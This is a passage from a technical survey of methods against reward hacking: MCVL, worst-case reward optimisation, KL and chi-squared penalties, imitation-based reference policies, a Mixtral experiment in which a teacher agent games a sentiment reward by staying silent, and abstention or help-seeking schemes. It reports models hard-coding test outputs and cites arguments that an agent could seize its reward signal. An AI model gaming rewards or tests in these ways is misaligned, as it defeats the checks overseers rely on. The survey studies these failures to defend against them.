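Opryshko and colleagues propose Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which filters training data instead of penalising distance from a trusted policy. When a transition's reward differs from what a learned reward model predicts, MCVL simulates further training with and without that transition. It scores both resulting policies with its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the transition if including it lowers the score. In Box Moving, for example, learning from the spurious bonus leads to a policy that pushes the box down, which scores poorly under the current estimates.

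MCVL performed about as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and in three tasks with simulated robots. In the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as with the ordinary algorithm. MCVL needs no trusted policy, but it does need initial data free of reward hacking, so it relies on recorded rewards instead of recorded behaviour. In Tomato Watering it also needed a model of the true state of the world, because without one the illusion affected the scores too.

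Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, which worked nearly as often. They froze the reward model after the initial training and used its predictions in place of the observed rewards. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so the initial data for those tasks already contained enough information about the intended reward. In Absent Supervisor, however, errors in the frozen model led to reward hacking.

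### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the correlation assumption but choose the policy with the highest worst-case return across all rewards whose correlation with the proxy is r over the reference policy's visits.

One way to obtain their formula is to split the true reward into a part that the proxy captures and a part W that it misses:

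Z = r Z̃ + √(1 − r²) W

Over the reference policy's visits, W has mean zero and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. If a policy raises the proxy by g standard deviations, its true gain is rg + √(1 − r²) E[W], where the average is over the new policy's visits. The divergence limits both effects together, since g² + E[W]² ≤ χ². The worst case is therefore

r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)

In the earlier example with r = 0.8 and g = 1, the new bound guarantees a true gain of 0.8 when χ² is 1, while Theorem 5.1 guarantees 0.5. When χ² is 4, the new bound gives −0.24 and Theorem 5.1 gives −0.25. The new bound is as tight as possible, because for any policy some choice of W attains it.

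However, the two bounds are positive under the same condition, g > √((1 − r²)χ²). In the example, both reach zero when χ² is 2.78. The robust version can therefore change which policy looks best, but any policy it certifies as an improvement is also certified by Theorem 5.1.

Liu and colleagues test this max-min method in the same five environments. They also run ORPO with many more discriminator updates because they suspected its ratio estimates were poor. The first four columns of results show the true return, and the last two show the worst-case return in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero. Glucose returns are in thousands.

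| Environment | Reference | ORPO | ORPO, more discriminator training | Max-min | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

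The max-min method had a better worst case than ORPO in every environment, as expected, since it trains for the worst case. On the true reward, it beat ORPO in two environments and did worse in three. It beat the reference policy in all five, whereas ORPO did worse than the reference in the pandemic simulator. For the language model, an ensemble of reward models without this penalty scored 16.12, only slightly above the reference.

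All the worst-case scores are negative, even though keeping the reference policy would score zero. An exact max-min optimiser would never choose a policy with a negative score, so the algorithm does not find the exact max-min solution. The same failure appears at more cautious settings, where a lower assumed correlation should in theory keep the policy closer to the reference. At r = 0.1, the pandemic return instead fell to −18.5 and the tomato return to 0.13.

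Estimating the ratio between the two policies' visits is a likely weak point. Liu and colleagues prove an error bound for the discriminator that shrinks as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors and a fixed remainder, so halving the shrinking part takes 16 times as many samples. More discriminator training cut the time ORPO spent on unseen pairs by about half in traffic and by nearly 90% in the tomato gridworld, but the true return fell in both. A more accurate penalty protects better against the worst reward in the set, but the actual reward may be far from the worst.

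ORPO's results are also hard to reproduce at a given weight. In the tomato gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues report true returns of 8.6 and 8.0 at weights of 0.025 and 0.05. In a sweep by Liu and colleagues, ORPO scored below 1 at every weight from 0.021 to 0.05, although it reached 9.10 in their main comparison.

The worst reward in such a broad set may be one that no designer would intend. A second version of the method therefore considers only weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. Its worst-case scores over the proxy's own features were 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator. When Liu and colleagues used the true reward's features, which include commute time for traffic and political cost for the pandemic, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee depends on listing the features that matter, and a proxy is often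 flawed because one is missing. A designer can still use the worst-case weights to see which parts of the reward a policy might exploit.

One practical advantage of the max-min method is that Liu and colleagues select r mainly by the worst-case return rather than the true reward. They suggest starting with a moderate r, or estimating it from a sample of state-action pairs for which someone can supply the true reward.

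### Heavy-tailed errors and KL penalties

Language-model training mostly uses KL, which penalises very rare behaviour less than chi-squared does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can make the penalty useless when the reward model's errors have heavy tails, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

Suppose the proxy is the true quality of a response plus an independent error, and the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. Under the base model, an error above one million has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Now let a new policy produce such a response one time in a thousand and otherwise behave like the base model. Its average proxy reward rises by about 1,500, but its KL divergence is only

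0.001 ln(0.001/10⁻¹⁸) + 0.999 ln(0.999) ≈ 0.034 nats

The average quality has not changed, because the error is independent of quality. More extreme versions raise the penalised objective further. With a threshold of t and a share of 1/√t, the gain grows as √t while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases, so the objective has no maximum, whatever the penalty weight.

If the error were instead normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a KL divergence of 0.034 nats could raise its average by at most 0.22. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty can make true quality arbitrarily high.

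Chi-squared divergence handles this heavy-tailed example because it is about 10¹² for the policy above, and the square root of that, one million, far exceeds the proxy gain of 1,500. In general, raising the average error by g standard deviations requires a chi-squared divergence of at least g². Both this bound and Theorem 5.1 require the error to have finite variance.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme outputs from existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. Their theorem therefore describes a risk from future rewards more than an established cause of past failures. A real reward model has a largest possible output, so the gain cannot be infinite, but it may still be large enough to outweigh a KL penalty.

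### KL penalties in current language-model training

Since 2025, developers of reasoning models have often weakened or dropped the KL penalty. Many now base rewards on automatic checks, such as checking that a mathematical answer is correct or that a program passes its tests. A correct answer remains correct however far the model has moved from its starting point, which removes one of the main reasons for staying close.

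*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because of the danger of reward hacking, and kept a KL term with a weight of only 0.001. *DAPO* (2025) removed the term, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its initial behaviour. Its model scored 50% on a mathematics competition after half as many training steps as a similar DeepSeek model, which scored 47%. DAPO also changed several other parts of the algorithm and did not test the removal separately, so the result shows only that training can succeed without the penalty.

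Other developers have kept the KL penalty for stability. *ProRL* (2025) combined it with periodic resets, in which a recent version of the model becomes the new reference, and trained for more than 2,000 steps. Like the penalty in PPO-DICE, this slows the drift without limiting its total size. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength depends on the subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) still used a reverse KL penalty for mathematical reasoning.

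Automatic checks can also be flawed. Liu and colleagues mention language models that pass tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. Suppose the base model does this in one response out of a thousand. A policy that does it every time has a KL divergence from the base model of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the penalty is only 0.007, while the reward for passing is 1. Raising the weight to 0.2 would limit hard-coding to about 13% of responses if nothing else passed the tests. But the same weight would also limit genuine solutions to about 13% if the base model found them equally rarely and had no way to cheat.

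## What goes wrong when the trusted policy must itself be learned from examples?

ORPO can run its base policy whenever it needs to. Often, though, the designer has only recordings of a trusted person or controller and must fit a reference policy to them. In situations the recordings do not cover, the fitted policy may put nearly all its probability on an arbitrary action, so the penalty pushes the agent toward that action. It may instead spread its probability widely, so the penalty permits actions the demonstrator would never take.

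### When demonstrations are enough

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves that the approach works under favourable conditions. Its method, outlined in the first section, maximises

J(π) − λ KL(π ‖ π_BC)

where π_BC is the policy fitted to N expert trajectories (a step known as behaviour cloning) and the KL divergence is a sum over the H steps of an episode. With finitely many states and A actions, the cloned policy has a simple formula:

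π_BC(a | s) = (n(s, a) + 1)/(n(s) + A)

Here n is the number of times a state appears in the demonstrations at a given step. If a state appears 98 times, always with the same one of two actions, that action gets a probability of 99% and the other gets 1%. If a state never appears, each action gets 50%.

The guarantee follows from comparing the trained policy π̂ with the expert's policy π_E. If π̂ comes within ε_RL of the best penalised return, then

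J(π̂) ≥ J(π̂) − λ KL(π̂ ‖ π_BC) ≥ J(π_E) − λ KL(π_E ‖ π_BC) − ε_RL

The first step holds because KL divergence is never negative, and the second because the expert's policy is one of the candidates. The last divergence is at most on the order of SAH/N, ignoring logarithms, where S is the number of states. More demonstrations therefore justify a larger penalty weight, which in turn reduces the amount of exploration. To come within ε of the best return, the method needs on the order of

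H⁶S³A²/(Nε²)

episodes, so ten times as many demonstrations cut the requirement tenfold. But H and S have higher powers here than in the earlier bound for learning without demonstrations. The formula promises a saving only when N exceeds roughly H³S²A, which is 400,000 for ten states, four actions and ten steps. The rate is more informative than the absolute numbers.

The theorem assumes that the expert's return is within ε/2 of the best, that training takes place in the environment where the expert acted, and that the rewards are correct. The fitted policy must also give every action some minimum probability. In a second version, the reward is learned from human preferences between pairs of the clone's trajectories, and the rate is the same if there are enough preferences and demonstrations. If the expert is deterministic, however, that many demonstrations already make the clone nearly optimal,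 and further training adds little.

The proof shows that the penalty does not rule out a good policy, but the proof does not bound how far π̂ departs from the expert.

### Overconfidence away from the demonstrations

Robots usually need continuous actions, such as torques, so the cloned policy is typically a neural network that outputs a mean μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀ for each state. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows that σ₀ can shrink towards zero far from the demonstrations, where it ought to be large.

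The effect on the penalty follows from the formula for two normal distributions. Apart from a constant that cancels, the average of ln π over the policy's actions is −ln σ − ½, and the average of −ln π₀ is ln σ₀ + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²). Adding them gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½

The penalty's derivative with respect to the policy's mean is (μ − μ₀)/σ₀², so reducing σ₀ tenfold makes the pull towards μ₀ a hundred times stronger.

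In the table, the policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean 0.5 away from the reference mean. The last column shows how far the optimal mean moves from μ₀ towards the best action, assuming that the expected return falls by half the squared distance from the best action and that the penalty weight is 0.01.

| σ₀ | KL divergence (nats) | Pull on the mean | Share of the way to the best action |
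|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1,297 | 5,000 | 1% |

In the last row, the policy hardly moves from μ₀, even if no demonstration supports μ₀. The penalty also pulls the policy's standard deviation towards σ₀, so the policy stops trying other actions.

The collapse happens because training fits the network to the demonstrated actions, and nothing in the data discourages a small σ₀ elsewhere. Rudner and colleagues found that the variance off the demonstrated paths kept falling during training. Adding an entropy bonus or a penalty on the network's weights did not prevent this.

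One experiment isolated the effect of the reference policy's variance on simulated walking robots. It fixed the policy's mean, which achieved 60% of optimal performance, and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 everywhere. As the variance fell, the penalty and its gradients grew enormously, and returns stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

A minimum variance stops the gradients from exploding, but the penalty still pulls the policy in the wrong direction. The networks in the paper's other comparisons already had a minimum of about 0.01, as in the middle row of the table. The variance has to rise in unfamiliar states so that the penalty weakens where no evidence supports the reference policy.

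### Uncertainty from a Gaussian process

Rudner and colleagues replace the network with a Gaussian process, which predicts actions from a measure of similarity between states, k(s, s′). With a single demonstrated state s₁ and a prior variance of 1, the variance in state s is

1 − k(s, s₁)²

For a common choice of k, the variance is zero at s₁, 63% of its full value at one characteristic distance and 99.99% at three. Adding a noise term keeps it above zero at s₁ itself. (The paper's general formula has a plus sign where this minus sign belongs.)

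One test used a simulated hand that has to open a door. Several reference policies shared the same mean, which by itself opened the door about 80% of the time, and differed only in their variance. Neural networks, including ensembles, estimated the variance poorly, and policies trained with those estimates did worse than the mean alone, reaching a success rate of at most 20% before deteriorating. With variances from the Gaussian process, success rose to nearly 100%.

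The full method reached a stable 90% on this task within 100,000 steps, a quarter of what the previous leading method needed. On HalfCheetah it did as well with one demonstration as with 15. With all 15, the ensembles were competitive too, so the choice of model mattered less when demonstrations were plentiful. The method adds a modest amount of computation, with an epoch of training on 15,000 data points taking 47 seconds instead of 12. A larger difficulty is choosing a similarity measure for camera images, which is also a problem with Wasserstein distance.

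The large variance also removes most of the penalty in unfamiliar states. With σ₀ = 1, a policy whose standard deviation is 0.1 can centre its actions anywhere within one unit of μ₀ while incurring a penalty of at most 2.3 nats per step. Rudner and colleagues want this freedom because their rewards are correct and exploration finds better actions. If the reward is flawed, the policy can use the same freedom to exploit the flaw.

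### Small divergences that do not add up

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study this opposite failure in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. In their first example, the demonstrator's coin never lands heads, while the clone's coin lands heads 1% of the time. KL(demonstrator ‖ clone) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the clone looks like a close match. A policy that copies the clone exactly has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy ‖ demonstrator) is infinite because the policy sometimes produces heads and the demonstrator never does.

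Safety depends on KL(policy ‖ demonstrator), but cloning controls only KL(demonstrator ‖ clone) and the penalty controls only KL(policy ‖ clone). KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the two controlled divergences can be small while KL(policy ‖ demonstrator) is infinite.

*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies how a learner can directly make the third kind of divergence small, and how much it gains from full feedback instead of feedback on actions alone. Its analysis assumes that the divergence is finite and that a few extreme trajectories do not account for most of it, an assumption that the coin example violates.

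### How a Bayesian imitator leaves room for other behaviour

Cohen and colleagues argue that even a careful Bayesian imitator cannot give forbidden actions a negligible probability in new situations. Such an imitator assigns a weight to each hypothesis about the demonstrator, multiplies it by the probability that the hypothesis gave to each recorded action, and averages the hypotheses' predictions using the updated weights.

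Suppose an imitator of the toy robot's operator has two hypotheses. The first, with a weight of 99.9%, is that the operator always chooses short steps. The second, with a weight of 0.1%, is that the operator chooses short steps until it first snows and long strides from then on. A million recorded steps without snow leave both weights unchanged, because both hypotheses predicted every step correctly.

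When snow falls, a policy that takes a long stride incurs a KL penalty of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The imitator then conditions on that stride as though the operator had chosen it, which rules out the first hypothesis and leaves it predicting long strides with certainty. The policy can therefore take long strides forever with no further penalty. If the reference policy depended only on the current state, the penalty would grow by 6.9 nats at every step.

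Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues extends this to an imitator whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs, each with a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours simple explanations. Suppose an event E occurs for the first time, and choose any target v below the best expected utility. Some policy then achieves more than v, and its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its lifetime is at most Δ ln 2 nats, where

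Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, U is the utility function, ξ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a small constant. (The printed bound is Δ/ln 2, which is valid but about twice as large.)

The proof has five steps:

1. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrator, and write a second program that behaves identically until E happens. After E, it searches for a policy worth more than v and follows that policy.
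2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. Since every hypothesis has such a partner, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight predicts that the demonstrator will pursue high utility after E.
5. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-utility policy gives it. The log-ratio never exceeds Δ ln 2, and neither does its average, the KL divergence.

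The bound does not grow with the policy's remaining lifetime. If Δ is 1,000 bits, the total is 693 nats, or about 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the whole penalty is about 69, while rewards of up to 1 per action could total a million.

### Why more data helps slowly

The number of demonstrations does not appear in the theorem. More data matters only because more simple events will already have happened, which leaves more complex ones for E. But simple new events keep occurring. Reaching a particular time step is an event, and the number 10¹² takes barely more code to write than 10⁹. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can copy the imitator exactly until such an event, using none of its KL allowance, and then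 switch to different behavior.

This is consistent with the 1/N rate in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, which concerns how well the clone predicts the expert's own behaviour. A small weight on wrong hypotheses hardly affects those predictions.

Limiting total variation instead of KL would make the problem worse. A limit of 0.01 lets a policy move 1% of its probability to the highest-reward behaviour, even if the designer knows the trusted policy exactly and that policy never behaves that way.

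### What the theorem assumes

Solomonoff induction is not computable, and no real imitator considers every program. The theorem applies to neural networks only to the extent that they, like Solomonoff induction, favor simple explanations and are slow to rule them out. The overconfident networks of Rudner and colleagues do the opposite, at least on small sets of robot demonstrations.

The imitator must also treat the agent's actions as evidence about the demonstrator. Language models do something similar, because they continue whatever text they receive. A robot controller that considers only the current state does not, so when it serves as the reference, each unusual action adds to the penalty separately.

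The term K(vξ) need not be large, even though the probability of a long history is a complicated number, because v can be any value just below the optimum. To get within 1% of the optimum, a program needs about seven bits for the leading digits of vξ, plus a number giving its order of magnitude. This comes to around 50 bits in total even for a history with a probability of 2 to the power of minus one billion.

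A more serious limitation is that the theorem proves only that a policy exists. Training might never find it, especially if it requires long-range planning. The theorem also measures utility by the imitator's own predictions of the environment, which may be wrong. And it does not prove that high utility is harmful. Cohen and colleagues base that claim on other work on flawed rewards, including arguments that a capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal.

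The imitator alone would behave well almost all the time. In the snow example, it would choose the long stride once in a thousand cases, but after optimisation the policy would choose it every time. In a separate paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter reject several arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction.

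### A teacher that learns to stay silent

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model much weaker than today's. In a simulated conversation of 256 tokens, the agent writes the teacher's lines and Mixtral writes the student's. After each student reply, the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate model rates the reply. Mixtral is also the reference policy for the teacher.

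A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because it was either too weak to stop a high-reward strategy or too strong for the agent to learn anything. The researchers therefore built a network that cannot exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned much less.

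With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of these empty exchanges. With 10 nats it could not keep the conversation silent throughout, but it used almost the whole budget moving in that direction. In both cases most of the divergence came from the first few responses, because Mixtral itself predicts more empty lines once a transcript contains several.

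GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it preferred the first policy in each pair.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral over the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| The 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The researchers then doubled the conversation's length but kept the total divergence budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty responses stayed about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. A small average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that behaviour has barely changed.

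These results support the part of the argument that says an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple pattern for a one-off penalty and then continue with almost no further penalty. They do not test the theorem's other parts. Silence is simple in its own right, whereas the theorem's policy is simple because a short program can search for high reward. No unprecedented event triggers the change, and Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator.

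The experiment also did not measure the divergence from real teachers. Cohen and colleagues infer that it exceeds 10 nats because they doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. That seems right for the consistently silent agent, but it is a judgement about the training data. Settling the matter would require a comparison with a penalty based on the teachers' true probabilities, which is impossible to run.

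### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose fixing this with a more pessimistic reference policy, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The policy ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those above it. Each action gets the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and the leftover is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

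Suppose two hypotheses remain. One gives short steps a probability of 0.9 and long strides 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, which is 0.6 for short steps and 0.1 for long strides, and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. In the snow example, no action has a positive probability under both hypotheses, so if α is small enough to keep both, every action gets probability zero and the imitator always asks for help.

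If the true demonstrator is among the remaining hypotheses, the pessimistic probability ν_α(a) of an action can never exceed the demonstrator's. Hence

KL(π ‖ ν_α) ≥ KL(π ‖ demonstrator)

A policy that stays within a KL budget relative to the imitator therefore also stays within it relative to the demonstrator, which is the direction that matters for safety. A policy with a finite penalty never takes an action that the demonstrator never takes. With probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight, the true hypothesis stays in the set at all times. If w is one in a million, 99% confidence requires an α of 10⁻⁸.

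A smaller α keeps more hypotheses, so the imitator asks for help more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the requests become rarer over time, because the expected sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. Unlike earlier theory, their proof doesn't require the environment to restart. In their toy example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 time steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. If all hypotheses start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to help much in predicting practical workloads.

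The guarantee fails if none of the hypotheses matches the demonstrator, which is likely when the demonstrator is a human and the set of models is small enough to be manageable. Choosing α also requires an estimate of w. Considering all programs is intractable, so Cohen and colleagues have not tested pessimistic regularisation. They suggest approximating the set with an ensemble, but where catastrophe is possible, only if there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis. The door-opening results support this caution, because the ensembles there did not represent uncertainty well enough.

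Pessimism also excludes useful actions that the demonstrator would not have thought of. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that people can recognise a good outcome, such as a cure for malaria, even when the steps towards it are unfamiliar. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach limits performance, though they expect it to allow some superhuman ability. Another reader suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of the text as well as to tokens. But summarising cannot increase KL divergence, so summaries of the silent lesson would diverge from summaries of Mixtral's output by at most 20 nats. The extra penalty would need a much larger weight or a better reference.

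### More practical ways to ask or abstain

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor for help. They score the agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so small risks add up: a 99.9% chance of safety per step leaves only 37% after 1,000 steps. They prove that, in general, the agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes can't be catastrophic, both the rate of asking and the gap between the agent's safety and the mentor's can approach zero.

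*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this model. Its agent acts alone when the current state is close to states where it has already asked for help, and otherwise asks again. The agent never observes the true probability of catastrophe, so it relies entirely on the mentor's answers. As with the Gaussian process, its behavior depends heavily on how distance between states is measured.

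Agreement between existing models is easier to compute than agreement between all programs. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm for combining k models when at least s of them are safe but it isn't known which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it abstains. When s is 1, the first average is the lowest probability any model gives the output, the same minimum that the pessimistic imitator uses.

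The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If two of three models are safe, their output distributions overlap by 20%, and R is 20, the algorithm abstains at most 12% of the time. If the two safest models have an average risk of one in a million, the chance of an unsafe output is at most one in 50,000. But for long texts, the overlap between two language models can be exponentially small even when both are safe, in which case the algorithm almost always abstains. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better for short or tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas.
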